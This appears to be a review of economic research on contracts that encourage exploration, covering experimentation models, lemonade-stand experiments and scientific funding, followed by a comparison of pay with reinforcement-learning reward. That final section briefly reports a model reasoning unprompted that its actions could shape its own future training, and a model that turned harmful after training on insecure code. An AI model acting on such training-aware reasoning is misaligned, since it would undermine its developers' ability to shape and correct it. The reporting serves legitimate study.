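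The prospect of learning does change the agent's best first-period share. With two equally weighted periods and the numbers above, it rises from 0.40 to about 0.44 if new actions may appear between the periods, because a higher share makes it harder for valuable actions to remain hidden. If the possible actions stay the same, it falls to about 0.36. In that case, the first agent's choice also shows which actions are not available, because he would have taken anything better for himself. The principal can therefore safely reuse the first contract with some modification, which is worth more to the principal if that contract left him a larger share of output.

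Linear pay resembles the piece rate that worked poorly in the two-method example, but the two results apply to different problems. Each of Liu's agents works for one period and cares only about that period's pay, so nobody has to accept a loss now for a later reward. The principal does the exploring, by watching what well-informed agents choose. He also sees each action's cost and its whole range of results, much more than Manso's principal sees. Liu therefore offers a reason to keep contracts simple when agents already know their options, but an agent who still has to discover whether a method works needs an incentive to wait for the second result.

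## Contracts for projects that may be impossible

In the two-method example, an agent whose new method fails can go back to the known one. A chemist testing an unproven idea for a drug may have no known method to go back to. If the idea is wrong, no amount of work will produce the drug, and each failed attempt makes it more likely that the idea is wrong. Economists model this as a project that is either feasible or impossible. If it is feasible, each period of work has a fixed chance of success, and the first success ends the job. The agent chooses only whether to work or shirk, and the principal sees only whether he has succeeded.

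A period without success is evidence against the project only if the agent worked. An agent who secretly shirked learns nothing and stays as hopeful as before, but the principal, who thinks he worked, becomes more pessimistic, so she sets the next bonus high enough to motivate a discouraged agent. The shirker isn't discouraged, so he profits from the larger bonus, as with belief manipulation over ability. Because he gains from delay, the principal has to pay him to start at once.

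### The price of starting at once

Suppose a project is feasible with probability 0.5, work on a feasible project succeeds with probability 0.5 per period, and effort costs 1 per period. There are two periods and no discounting. Of 100 such projects, 25 succeed in the first period. Of the 75 that remain, 25 are feasible, so the chance of feasibility has fallen to one third, and work in the second period succeeds with probability one sixth. The bonus for a second-period success must therefore be 6 to cover the cost of effort.

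On its own, the first period would need a bonus of only 4, because 0.25 × 4 covers the cost of effort. But an agent who shirks in the first period still gives the project an even chance. If he works in the second, he expects 0.25 × 6 − 1 = 0.5, whereas with bonuses of 4 and 6 he would gain nothing by working in both periods. For him to start at once, the first bonus b must satisfy

0.25b − 1 ≥ 0.5,

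so it must also be 6. The agent then has a *rent* of 0.5, meaning a gain beyond the cost of his effort, although he never actually delays.

Lee, Fuchs and Dumav (2024), in *Exploitation Payoffs and Incentives for Exploration*, divide such a bonus into two parts. Here, 4 of the 6 pays for effort, and the other 2 compensates the agent for the second period, which he gives up by succeeding. Only a feasible project can succeed, and if the project is feasible, the second period is worth 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 2 to him. Lee and colleagues also show that the principal only has to deter the agent from shirking once. An agent who has shirked once is more hopeful about the project than the principal is, so the later bonuses look better to him and he has less reason to shirk again.

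The rent grows quickly if the principal allows more attempts. Without discounting, the cheapest contract pays the same bonus in every period, and that bonus has to be large enough to motivate the last attempt, which is the least likely to succeed. The table assumes that a success is worth 20 to the principal.

| Attempts allowed | Chance that the last one succeeds, if reached | Bonus | Overall chance of success | Agent's rent | Principal's profit | Joint surplus |
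|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 6 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 5.25 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.44 | 2.00 | 4.38 | 6.38 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 18 | 0.47 | 5.50 | 0.94 | 6.44 |

Four attempts would maximize the two parties' joint surplus, but the principal stops after two because a third would add about 0.63 to that surplus and 1.50 to the agent's rent. In the two-method example, by contrast, the principal could want exploration even when it slightly reduced the joint surplus.

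### Why bonuses rise when the agent is impatient

An agent who discounts the future gains less by waiting, so the principal can start with a lower bonus. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, derive a simple rule. With δ for the discount factor,

bonus now = (1 − δ) × bonus that would be enough on its own + δ × next period's bonus.

In the two-period example, the second bonus is 6 whatever the discount factor. The first is 5.8 if the discount factor is 0.9 and 5 if it is 0.5. The later bonus is higher because the project looks less likely to succeed by then and the agent would not continue for less, not because the contract rewards slowness.

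The bonuses can rise only so steeply if the agent can hide a success. With bonuses of 4 and 6 and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent who succeeded in the first period would wait until the second to announce it, because the later bonus is worth 5.4 to him in the first period. With a first bonus of 5.8, he would announce it immediately. Halac and colleagues show that under their contracts the agent never gains by hiding a success.

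### Principals who cannot promise to stop

The analysis so far assumed that the principal could promise at the start how many attempts he would allow. Suppose he cannot, and a success is worth only 8. He would like to allow just one attempt, with a bonus of 4, for a profit of 1.00. But if that attempt fails, he would gain from offering a second, because a bonus of 6 still leaves him 2 from a success. An agent who expects that offer will not make the first attempt for a bonus below 6, so the principal's profit falls to 0.75.

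Hörner and Samuelson (2009), in *Incentives for Experimenting Agents*, call this a *dynamic agency cost*. The more an agent can expect to earn after a failure, the more it costs to motivate him now. A principal may therefore choose to delay funding. If the delay makes both parties value the second attempt half as much, the first bonus falls to 5 and the principal's profit recovers to about 0.88. Promises aren't binding in their model, so the delay helps only if the agent has reason to believe that the principal will carry it out. In the most efficient arrangements they find, the agent works as much as possible in an initial phase, and the parties then switch to the worst continuation that their incentives can sustain. The poor prospects after that phase make it cheaper to motivate the agent early on.

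*The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2001) models an entrepreneur who has no money of his own. He asks an investor for funds in each period and can spend them on the project or on himself. The investor will provide funds only if he expects to get his money back, and the entrepreneur will invest them only if he expects to gain at least as much as he would by keeping them. Even the last round of funding must therefore have an expected return of twice its cost, so funding stops when the project is still twice as likely to be feasible as it would be at the efficient stopping point.

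Bergemann and Hege find that an investor who can watch the entrepreneur does worse than one who can't, provided that he can't prove in court what he sees and can't commit himself to refuse further funding. If he sees the entrepreneur divert the money, both know that they have learned nothing about the project. It is as promising as before, so the entrepreneur can ask for the same funding again, in principle forever. An investor who can't watch treats the lack of success as bad news about the project and stops paying after a limited number of rounds, whatever the entrepreneur has done. An entrepreneur who can't be watched earns an extra rent from knowing more than the investor, but this costs less than the threat of endless diversion.

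For example, suppose full funding costs 0.5 a year, a fully funded feasible project succeeds at a rate of 0.5 a year, success is worth 6, and the discount rate is 0.1. Efficient funding would continue until the chance of feasibility fell to one sixth, but both kinds of investor stop at one third. Bergemann and Hege's formulas imply that the investor who can watch never provides more than 80 percent of full funding, and cuts it to almost nothing as the chance approaches one third. The investor who can't watch provides 85 percent when the chance is 0.9, reaches full funding when the chance has dropped to 0.75, and maintains it until he stops.

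This ranking depends on the project being open-ended. With a short enough fixed deadline, the entrepreneur could not divert funds for long anyway, and the investor would do better to watch the entrepreneur. Bergemann and Hege also assume that an investor who starts without the means to watch never acquires them.

The entrepreneur's reward falls over time in this model. He makes the offers, so he keeps everything beyond what the investor needs to break even. In the example, his share of the value of success is 81 percent when the chance of feasibility is 0.9 and 50 percent when it is one third, because the investor has to recover the same outlay from a less likely success. The smaller reward is still enough to make him invest, since he has less future funding to lose by succeeding.

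### When the agent knows his own ability

If the agent has money of his own, the principal can take back the rent from secret delay. In the two-period example, he could charge a fee of 0.5 at the start and then pay the bonus of 6. Or he could advance the agent 5.5 and demand 6 back if there is no success by the end. Halac and colleagues compare this second contract to a publisher's advance, which an author may have to return if he does not deliver the book.

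Halac and colleagues prove that when contracts can include fees, hidden effort alone does no harm, because the principal can in effect sell the project to the agent, who then works for exactly as long as he should. Private information about ability alone does no harm either, because a principal who can see effort can pay for it. Hidden effort and private information about ability usually do harm when they occur together.

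To see why, suppose that a success is worth 8 and that, in each period, less able agents succeed on a feasible project with probability 0.5 and more able agents with probability 0.6. Under their contract, the less able agents pay a fee of 0.5 and receive a bonus of 6 if they succeed in either of two periods, which leaves them no gain. An able agent who took this contract would gain 0.32, because he would collect the bonus more often. The principal has to offer him at least 0.32 in his own contract, or he will pretend to be less able. If the contract for the less able allowed only one attempt, with a bonus of 4 and no fee, he would gain only 0.20 by pretending.

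Removing the second attempt thus saves the principal 0.12 for every able agent and loses him 0.25 in surplus for every less able one. If 60 percent of agents are able, he keeps the second attempt. If 70 percent are able, he removes it, and the overall chance of success falls from about 40 to 37 percent even though more agents are able.

Halac and colleagues prove that the able agent always works for the efficient length of time, while the less able one never works longer than is efficient and typically stops too soon. They suggest this may help explain why farmers in poor countries are slow to adopt new technologies. Companies there often sell farmers seed and agree to buy the crop at set prices, which is much like selling a project for a fee and paying bonuses later. They also discuss a field experiment in Zambia that paid farmers for trees still alive after one year. Of the farmers who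 had paid something for their trees, 35 percent had none left by then. The theory suggests rewards that depend on when a farmer succeeds. But farmers may abandon trees for many reasons, so the figure does not show that the timing of the reward was the cause.

The less able agent stops early only because each failure makes the project seem less likely to be feasible. If everyone knew that the project was feasible, another attempt would always be worth as much as the first, and the principal would either not hire the less able agent or let him work as long as the able one.

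A more able agent may be right to give up on a project sooner than a less able one, because his failure is stronger evidence that the project is impossible. Suppose a project has an even chance of being feasible, and that if it is, the more able agent succeeds on each attempt with probability 0.7 and the less able agent with probability 0.5. After one failure, the more able agent's chance of succeeding on the next attempt is 16.2 percent, compared with 16.7 percent for the less able agent.

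Wang, Liang and Sun, in *Dynamic Contract Design with Learning*, study a job in which neither the firm nor the agent knows the agent's ability, and a success does not end the work. Their example is a sales representative in a new market. The best contract could depend on the entire record of good and bad periods, and 20 periods can produce more than a million records. The firm would also have to account for every pattern of past shirking that the agent might be hiding.

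Wang and colleagues therefore look for simple contracts that come close to the best. Under their contracts, pay and dismissal depend only on the date and the number of successes so far. They compare the firm's profit with the total surplus the parties could create if they knew the agent's ability. The shortfall grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of periods, so the bound for 10,000 periods is only about twice the bound for 100. No contract, however complicated, can make the shortfall grow more slowly.

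### When there are several approaches to one problem

A chemist whose first compound fails can try another. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, a failure may mean that the approach was wrong or that the whole problem is hard. Even a good approach takes a long time on a hard problem, so if the other approaches also fail, the solver may do best to return to one he had abandoned.

The contract between the investor and the entrepreneur has to encourage new approaches soon, which favours larger rewards for early success. Growing pessimism favours larger rewards for later success. If even a hard problem is solvable, the first effect is eventually stronger, and the entrepreneur's share falls towards the cost of a new approach divided by the chance that it is valid. Below that share, he would not devise another approach. With a cost of 0.3 and a chance of 0.9, the limit is one third. In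 one simulation with these values, the parties begin 95 percent sure that the problem is easy. The share falls at first, rises for a while as failures make them doubt this, and then falls again. If a hard problem is impossible to solve, and the parties think from the start that theirs is fairly likely to be hard, the contract offers more for later success.

Whether bonuses should rise or fall over time therefore depends on what the agent would do if left alone. If he tends to put off work, bonuses should rise, or at least hold steady, as success looks less likely. But an agent who works willingly and sticks to his old approaches needs a larger reward for succeeding early than for succeeding late, unless he is quickly becoming discouraged.

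### When success is followed by production

In most of these models, the principal and the agent divide the value of a success, so whatever the agent is promised comes out of the principal's share. Lee and colleagues instead consider a success that opens a second phase, such as making and selling a product. If the agent needs motivating in that phase too, promising him very little can reduce the principal's profit.

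Suppose that success in the two-period example leads to eight periods of ordinary production with the known method from the two-method example, at a piece rate of 4. In each of these periods, the agent gains 1 after effort and the principal keeps 3. At a lower rate, the agent would shirk and the principal would keep at most 2.5. Over the eight periods, success is worth 8 to the agent, more than the 6 he needs for two attempts at the project. His incentive constraint is *slack*, meaning he strictly prefers to work, so the principal does not have to add a bonus for exploring.

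Production can even lead the principal to allow more exploration than a prize would. The eight periods create a joint surplus of 32. If success instead brought a prize of 32 to divide, the principal would earn 9.75 by allowing two attempts and 9.63 by allowing three, so he would stop after two. With production, he earns 9.00 by allowing two attempts and 9.63 by allowing three, so he allows the third. The agent needs a total gain of 10 from success to make a third attempt, but production already gives it 8, so the principal only has to add a bonus of 2.

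The agent's reward also follows a different path over time. When a success is a prize, Lee and colleagues find that the reward rises until the principal ends the project. When a success leads to production, the reward can stay constant while the constraint is slack, and it rises only if the project's prospects become so poor that the agent needs more. In some cases that never happens before the deadline, and the contract then resembles the *milestone contracts* of venture capital, which promise an entrepreneur a fixed share of the company if he reaches a stated goal in time. Steadily rising rewards fit that industry less well, because an entrepreneur's share usually shrinks with each new round of funding.

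## Evidence from people and organisations

Piece rates raise output in routine work, as Lazear found among Safelite windshield installers. Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, also cite Shearer's field experiment, which had a similar result among Canadian tree planters, and a laboratory experiment by Dickinson in which people typed more letters when their pay depended more closely on their output. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Pay for performance schemes and manufacturing worker productivity*, estimated that a 10 percent higher piece rate raises output by about 2.8 percent at a Chinese manufacturer.

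Rewards can worsen performance on work that requires a new idea. In a 1962 experiment that Ederer and Manso describe in their review, Glucksberg gave people a candle, a book of matches and a box of thumbtacks and asked them to mount the candle on a vertical screen. The solution was to use the box as a platform. People who expected no reward solved the problem significantly faster than people who expected one. From this and similar experiments, some psychologists concluded that employers should not use money to motivate creative work at all. Manso's theory suggests that employers should still use money but change which results they reward.

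### A lemonade stand with a good but inferior recipe

To test this, Ederer and Manso recruited 379 people at a Harvard laboratory, each of whom ran a simulated lemonade stand for up to 20 periods. In every period, they chose a location, a price, a colour and the amounts of sugar and lemon, from about 6.2 million possible combinations. In a letter, the stand's previous manager recommended selling expensive green lemonade, with plenty of lemon and little sugar, in the business district. The advice was accurate for that location, but the manager had never tried another, and the stand could earn more at the school with cheap, sweet, pink lemonade. A subject who moved there had to make large changes to at least two other features before profits matched those in the business district.

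Ederer and Manso randomly assigned participants to five groups that were paid differently. One group received a fixed wage of 50 francs (50 cents) per period. Another received half of all profits. A third received nothing for the first ten periods and half of the profits from the last ten. This *exploration contract* is a simple version of the one Manso derived. The other two groups had the exploration contract under threat of dismissal, one with severance pay and one without.

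| Pay | Choices outside the business district, periods 1–10 | Subjects at the school in the last period | Average of subjects' best single-period profits, in francs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% | 128 |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% | 117 |
| Exploration contract | 82% | 80% | 145 |
| Exploration contract with threat of dismissal | 47% | 45% | 126 |
| The same, with severance pay | 59% | 65% | 134 |

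The exploration contract did better than the fixed wage and the profit share by margins too large to attribute to chance. The gap between the fixed wage and the profit share is less certain, because chance alone would produce one that large about 9 percent of the time. Over all 20 periods, subjects with the exploration contract made an average profit of 111 francs per period, compared with 102 on the fixed wage and 96 on the profit share. Their average pay was also the lowest of the three groups.

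### Why the other groups found less

Every subject had a table for recording choices and profits. Of those on the exploration contract, 82 percent kept careful records, compared with 55 percent of those on the fixed wage. Subjects on the fixed wage also spent less time on each decision, 24 seconds compared with 31. They tried other locations fairly often, but less systematically, and they kept varying their recipes in the second half, when they had little time left to use a discovery.

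Subjects on the exploration contract put in more effort than those on the fixed wage even during the first ten periods, when neither group's pay depended on profits. Standard models of repeated effort, which leave out learning, imply that the exploration group should have idled until profits began to count towards their pay. They evidently treated the early periods as an investment.

Subjects on the profit share took almost as long over each decision, 30 seconds, but used the time to refine the manager's recipe. The more risk-averse of these subjects explored less and were less likely to end at the school. Risk aversion made no significant difference under the fixed wage or the exploration contract, where early failures could not reduce anybody's pay. Even the less risk-averse subjects found the school less often on the profit share than with the exploration contract, so risk aversion is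 not the whole explanation. Ederer and Manso also caution that they assigned pay at random but could not do the same with attitudes to risk, so some other trait that goes with risk aversion may be responsible.

Even on the profit share, subjects would have earned more, on average, by exploring. A subject who earned half of 111 francs in each of 20 periods would have received 1,110 francs, while the profit-share group received about 960. As in the two-method example when both methods take equal effort, the later gains outweighed the early losses. But the subjects could not know in advance what the school was worth, and even someone who was not risk-averse would have stayed in the business district if they expected little from the school.

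The contract might also have influenced what subjects expected, because someone who learns that only the last ten periods count may infer that the experimenter wants him to explore. Ederer and Manso therefore showed 70 more subjects both the profit share and the exploration contract, and had each subject roll a die to decide which one applied. Of those who rolled the exploration contract, 69 percent ended at the school, compared with 39 percent of those who rolled the profit share.

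In a second experiment, 30 people in Los Angeles knew the possible payoffs in advance. In each of two periods, a subject could stay at home, prospect a familiar mountain that yielded 100 gold nuggets half the time, or try a new mountain that would yield 100 every time if it was rich and nothing if it was poor. Prospecting cost 0.25 nuggets on the familiar mountain and 0.75 on the new one. With a 35 percent chance that the new mountain was rich, exploring raised expected revenue over both periods from 100 to 102.5 but cost an extra 0.675. A subject who received 10 percent of all revenue would gain only 0.25 from the extra gold, less than the added cost, so the familiar mountain was the better choice. Under this scheme, 9 of the 30 subjects tried the new mountain first. When the same people received 10 percent of second-period revenue only, 24 did.

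When the new mountain had only a 5 percent chance of being rich, the exploration contract earned the principal less than a contract that paid subjects a share of all revenue. The principal's expected profit was about 59, compared with 76, and more than half of the subjects stayed at home in the first period. When the chance was 35 percent, the exploration contract earned the principal more, 91 compared with 87. A principal should therefore have some reason to think a new method is promising before they stop paying for early results.

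### Dismissal and severance pay

When subjects faced the threat of dismissal, the lemonade game ended after ten periods if their total profits were below 800 francs. They could reach that total without leaving the business district, and many played safe. Severance pay of 250 francs made them somewhat bolder. It replaced much of the income they would lose if dismissed. A subject making a profit of 80 francs per period, just enough to keep the job, would have received 400 francs for the last ten periods.

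The evidence that the threat did harm is stronger than the evidence that severance pay helped. The figures of 45 and 65 percent leave out the subjects whose game ended early, who were 13 of the 71 without severance pay and 21 of the 78 with it. When Ederer and Manso counted all subjects by their location after ten periods, the threat without severance pay still clearly reduced the number who had found the school. The improvement from severance pay was small enough to be due to chance.

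### Replication and related experiments

A direct replication, *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”* (Huang, Jiang and Li, 2025), began in 2025. The researchers planned to repeat all five treatments with at least 379 people in Shanghai, and the three treatments without dismissal with at least 144 people in the United States. In March 2026, their registry entry still listed the trial as ongoing and due to end in April.

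Matthewes, Nassar and Zihlmann (2022), in *Fostering innovation*, had already used the lemonade stand with 90 people in Strasbourg, all of whom received half of all profits. They asked some subjects to describe their strategy every few periods, hoping to draw attention away from the risk of failure. Those subjects made 133 on average in the final period, compared with 146 for subjects who were not asked to, a difference that could be due to chance. Matthewes and colleagues had decided beforehand to stop at 90 subjects if the effects looked small, so the experiment could not detect a modest effect in either direction.

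The group that wrote no reports made 146 in the final period. Ederer and Manso's subjects made only 111 with the same profit share and payoffs, and 140 with the exploration contract. The Strasbourg experiment didn't test an exploration contract, so we don't know whether one would have raised profits further. But the harm from paying for present profits seems to vary a good deal from one group of people to another.

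Results also differ across other experiments on pay and creativity. Matthewes and colleagues cite one in which piece rates increased effort but not creative output, and others in which bonuses increased creative output and rewards for employees' ideas substantially improved the ideas. Many of these experiments vary how much people are paid for a result, so they do not test Manso's claim about when people should be paid for it.

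### Long and short funding for scientists

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. Its reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third project anyway, knowing that his funding would end if he had no results in time. The method worked, and he later shared a Nobel prize for it.

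Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, asked whether different funding terms would lead more scientists to pursue risky research. A typical NIH grant lasted three to five years, paid for a specified project and was hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, appointed scientists for about five years and let them change direction. If it did not renew an appointment, it funded the laboratory for two more years.

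HHMI's first review was lenient in practice, ending about 16 percent of appointments, compared with 28 percent at the second. A scientist's achievements in the preceding term significantly improved the chances of renewal only at the second review. This resembles Manso's contract, in which rewards depend on later results but not on the first.

HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, so Azoulay and colleagues had to construct a comparison. They began with 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 and 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and were funded mainly by the NIH. They then excluded people with no close counterpart in the other group, which left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI investigators before appointment in publications, funding and other characteristics. Finally,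 they compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

By this method, an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39 percent, the number among the most cited 5 percent in the field by 55 percent, and the number among the top 1 percent by 97 percent. The two groups' output stayed close for about three years and diverged only after four or five, so a funder that judged the programme after one three-year grant cycle would have seen no benefit.

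HHMI investigators also changed what they worked on. Their papers had newer subject keywords, and these overlapped about 10 percent less with the keywords of their earlier work. A wider range of journals cited the papers.

### Talent, money and freedom

HHMI looks for exceptional scientists, who might have outperformed others under any funding terms. Matching them with scientists who had similar past success removes part of this difference, and comparing each scientist with their own earlier record removes any advantage that stays constant. Neither method removes the advantage of someone who was about to make a breakthrough when HHMI chose them. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that the selectors may have been good at spotting such people.

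One argument against a pure talent effect is that HHMI investigators also had more failures. They published 35 percent more papers that did worse than the least cited paper of their earlier careers. This is weaker evidence of risk-taking than it appears, because they published more papers of every kind. If total output rose by 39 percent, 35 percent more failures means roughly the same failure rate as before, though the two estimates come from different methods. The share of their papers in the top 1 percent rose by about two fifths. A higher share of successes with a similar share of failures could reflect bolder research, but it could also reflect greater ability combined with somewhat riskier projects.

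Extra money is a plausible alternative explanation for the increase in output. HHMI's research budgets were generous, and its investigators published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists did. They also applied for fewer NIH grants between 2003 and 2008, an average of 3.2 compared with 5.1, which presumably left more time for research. Money explains the change of subject less well, since a richer laboratory could do more of the same work, though it could also afford to try something new without giving up its old projects.

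Prestige probably matters less. If the appointment itself attracted attention, papers written before a scientist joined HHMI would gain citations afterwards, but a separate study cited by Azoulay and colleagues found only a very modest effect. HHMI laboratories may also have attracted unusually adventurous students. The 73 investigators trained 83 later winners of early-career prizes, while the much larger comparison group trained 90.

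Freedom to change direction is harder to treat as a rival explanation, because exploration is worth little without it, as in the two-method example. A scientist whose grant commits him to a plan cannot easily drop a method that fails. HHMI gave freedom, patience, money and detailed feedback together, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much each contributed.

A laboratory experiment reported in *On Repeat* (2026) found that freedom in how to work can affect performance even when the pay formula does not. People who could switch back and forth between the parts of a task scored higher than people who had to work through them in sequence, by about 29 points in a lemonade-stand task and about 24 points in a Scrabble task. Paying for the sum of two component scores instead of the lower one made no significant difference in either task. The experiment did not vary when people earned their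 pay, so it provides no evidence for or against rewarding later results.

### Investors and lenders who tolerate failure

Venture capitalists differ in how long they support a struggling company. In *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, Tian and Wang (2014) found that companies with venture backing before they went public were significantly more innovative if their investors were more tolerant of failure. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Advantage of Tolerating Failure*, they measured tolerance by how long an investor had kept funding earlier companies before writing them off, and innovation by the number and impact of a company's patents. The relationship was much stronger when the investor had invested early. It lasted for years after the company went public, by which time the investor had typically sold its shares.

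Tian and Wang report that any tendency of innovative founders to seek out patient investors does not explain their result. Their sample includes only companies that did well enough to go public, so it cannot show how much tolerant investors lose on companies that fail. The effects of money and tolerance are again hard to separate, because Tian and Wang find that venture capitalists who are short of capital or worried about their own careers give up sooner.

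Bankruptcy law allows a comparison because neither founders nor investors choose its terms. In a study described in Ederer and Manso's review, Acharya and Subramanian examined countries that changed creditors' rights. Countries that strengthened those rights produced 9.7 percent fewer patents, and countries that weakened them produced 10.7 percent more. The decline was larger in technologically innovative industries, as one would expect if fear of failure caused it. However, governments may change other policies at the same time, and patent counts are a poor measure of how exploratory the work was.

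### When firms changed performance pay

Lee and Meyer-Doyle (2017), in *How Performance Incentives Shape Individual Exploration and Exploitation*, used records of sales employees' projects at a South Korean e-commerce firm to study what happened when performance pay became weaker. Employees explored relatively more, and their exploratory projects did better as they gained experience, especially in complex work. Most of the extra exploration came from people who were already high performers, so weaker pay for present output may mainly help those who have the skill to explore.

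Wu and Luo (2025), in *Does pay-for-performance distort researchers' innovation behavior?*, used a policy change to study performance pay at listed Chinese firms. They found that performance pay reduced the number of invention patents and increased the number of utility models, which protect lesser improvements. Researchers earned more by producing more of the lower-quality results, so counting all patents together would have made the incentive look more successful than it was.

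Weakening incentives also has drawbacks. Chen (2025) studied regulation that sharply reduced executives' cash incentives and found that executives retreated into a "quiet life", let cash pile up and turned their limited effort to political goals. More of the high performers also left. The Korean firm's high performers used their greater security to explore, but the careless record-keeping on the fixed wage also suggests that security alone does not guarantee exploration.

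Performance pay may even encourage some kinds of learning. In *Work and Grow Rich*, Makridis found suggestive evidence in American survey data that workers on performance pay invest more in their own skills. This fits the theory of learning by doing, but these workers may still stay with the methods they know.

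## How reward in reinforcement learning differs from pay

Participants in Ederer and Manso's lemonade-stand experiment read their pay rule before they started and could plan around it. A language model learning to repair programs may have no information that anyone is scoring it. Its designer collects many attempts, scores them and adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. A wage motivates an agent that already has goals, such as earning more or working less, while a training reward changes the policy itself, whether or not the policy has any goals.

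| | Worker paid by results | System trained on a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Private cost of effort | The worker bears it | None, unless the designer subtracts one from the reward |
| Right to refuse | The worker can turn down the job or quit | The system can refuse a task, but training scores the refusal too |
| Limited liability | Pay cannot be negative | Rewards can be negative |
| Commitment | The worker has to trust promises about later pay | Each update uses rewards already given |
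| What the other party observes | Usually results, not actions | Every recorded action, but not all of the processing behind it |
| Resets | Nobody can rerun a worker's year | The designer can restart a task or restore an earlier version |
| Copying | Skills pass slowly from one person to another | One update changes every copy |
| Cost of paying | Wages reduce the principal's profit | The reward is free, but computing time is not |

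### Offers and updates

An employer can get a worker to try something new by announcing a bonus for it. A training reward cannot do this, because it acts only on attempts the system has already made. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this with a policy that is just a table of probabilities for a fixed set of actions. Traits that correlated with high reward became more common even though the reward function ignored them. But a trait that none of the actions displayed could not become more or less common, even if it would have earned a high reward.

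*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows a formula for this process from population genetics. Write π for the share of attempts that show a behaviour, g for its average advantage in reward over the alternative, and κη for a constant that depends on the training recipe. Then

rate of change of log(π/(1 − π)) ≈ 2κη × g × π(1 − π).

A related equation for the reward itself, with its constant fitted on a single run, predicted the gains in 318 training runs with a correlation of 0.79.

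Suppose that the new method in the two-method example is good for every program in the training set, so that it succeeds 90 percent of the time and the known method 50 percent. The advantage g is then 0.4. According to the formula, raising the new method's share of attempts to half takes about eight times as much training when it starts at 1 percent as when it starts at 10 percent, and about 76 times as much when it starts at 0.1 percent. A larger reward speeds up all three cases. If the share starts at zero, it never reaches half, however large the reward.

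Large neural networks are harder to predict than a table of probabilities, because training on one behaviour can change others. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also gave dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. A behaviour the model has never tried may therefore appear as a side effect of training, but a designer can't rely on a reward to produce it.

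### Costs, promises and copies

In the two-method example, a worker on a piece rate of 4 avoids the new method because he alone bears its extra effort. The designer of an AI system can set the reward equal to the whole surplus, which is 10 for each success minus the computing cost of the method used. If that cost is 1 for the known method and 1.5 for the new one, the exploring plan has an average return of 8.125 and the known method 8, as for a self-employed cutter. An employer could achieve the same only by selling the job to the worker. A high reward costs the designer nothing, so the designer, unlike an employer, has no need to search for the cheapest contract.

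Limited liability, the rule that pay cannot be negative, also does not constrain reward. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation, compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same task. If half of them succeed, rewards of 4 for success and 0 for failure have the same effect as rewards of 2 and −2, because both put the successes 2 above the average and the failures 2 below it.

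Researchers can add features of pay that reward in ordinary training lacks. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that makes a series of decisions, bears a cost for each action and can stop participating at any step for a payoff of zero. Payments cannot be negative, and the principal commits to them at the start of each episode. The agent may also be wrong about how its environment works. In the paper's simulations, a principal who knew about the agent's mistakes promised larger payments than it did to an agent with accurate beliefs, but paid less because the mistaken agent overestimated what it would collect. This can only happen to an agent that acts on expectations about payment, and ordinary training does not require an agent to do so.

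For the same reason, ordinary training has no ratchet effect. The group average rises as the policy improves, so an attempt that once stood out becomes typical. A worker facing such a standard would hold back, but training doesn't encourage this in the policy, because it doesn't penalize an early attempt for the tougher comparison that later attempts will face.

This could change if a system took its own future training into account. *Misaligned!* cites a report on the model GLM-5.3 by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. In about one or two of every thousand attempts, the model reasoned, unprompted, that its present actions might become training data and affect its later behaviour. A system that acted on such reasoning would have something like a worker's interest in next year's pay rate.

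Under piece rates, two cutters who can imitate each other each prefer that the other explore first. Copies of a model do not compete in this way during training, because the designer pools their results and updates them together. If 1,000 copies can use a discovery in the second period, one trial still gives up a surplus of 1 in the first, but its expected later gain rises from 1.125 to 1,125. The designer can also check the record to see which method each copy used, whereas an employer who sees only a failure can hardly tell which method the worker used.

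### Two levels of exploration

Exploration can happen in the training process or in the behaviour of the finished policy. The training process explores by collecting varied attempts, usually with some randomness added to the system's choices. If 1 percent of attempts use the new method, about 15 percent of groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one that does. Once such an attempt is in the sample, training can strengthen whatever produced it, even if the attempt was not a deliberate experiment.

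*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies this to motivations as well as methods. It uses "motivations" to mean high-level features inside a model that influence its outputs. If two motivations would lead to equally good scores, which one training strengthens may depend on which appeared in the sampled attempts.

A finished policy explores when it tries something uncertain and changes what it does next based on the result. It can do this without randomness, for example by always trying the new method first and dropping it after a failure. Randomness alone is not enough, because a policy that picks a method by coin toss each time and ignores the results learns nothing.

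Whether training produces a policy that explores can depend on how many faults each episode covers. Suppose that every program has two faults, and that a new method suits 7/16 of the programs, but nothing in the code reveals which ones. If each episode covers only one fault, the new method succeeds 45 percent of the time and the known one 50 percent, so training favours the known method, and the finished policy will not explore however many attempts the designer collects. If an episode covers both faults, the policy can try the new method on the first and keep it for the second if it worked. This plan repairs 1.085 faults on average, compared with 1.0 for the known method, so training can strengthen it.

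If the model could learn to recognise suitable programs from their code, it would choose the right method at once and repair 1.35 faults on average. It would then need to explore only during training. So a designer who sees a policy go straight to one method can't tell from that alone whether it had explored enough during training.

### Is reward what the system is after?

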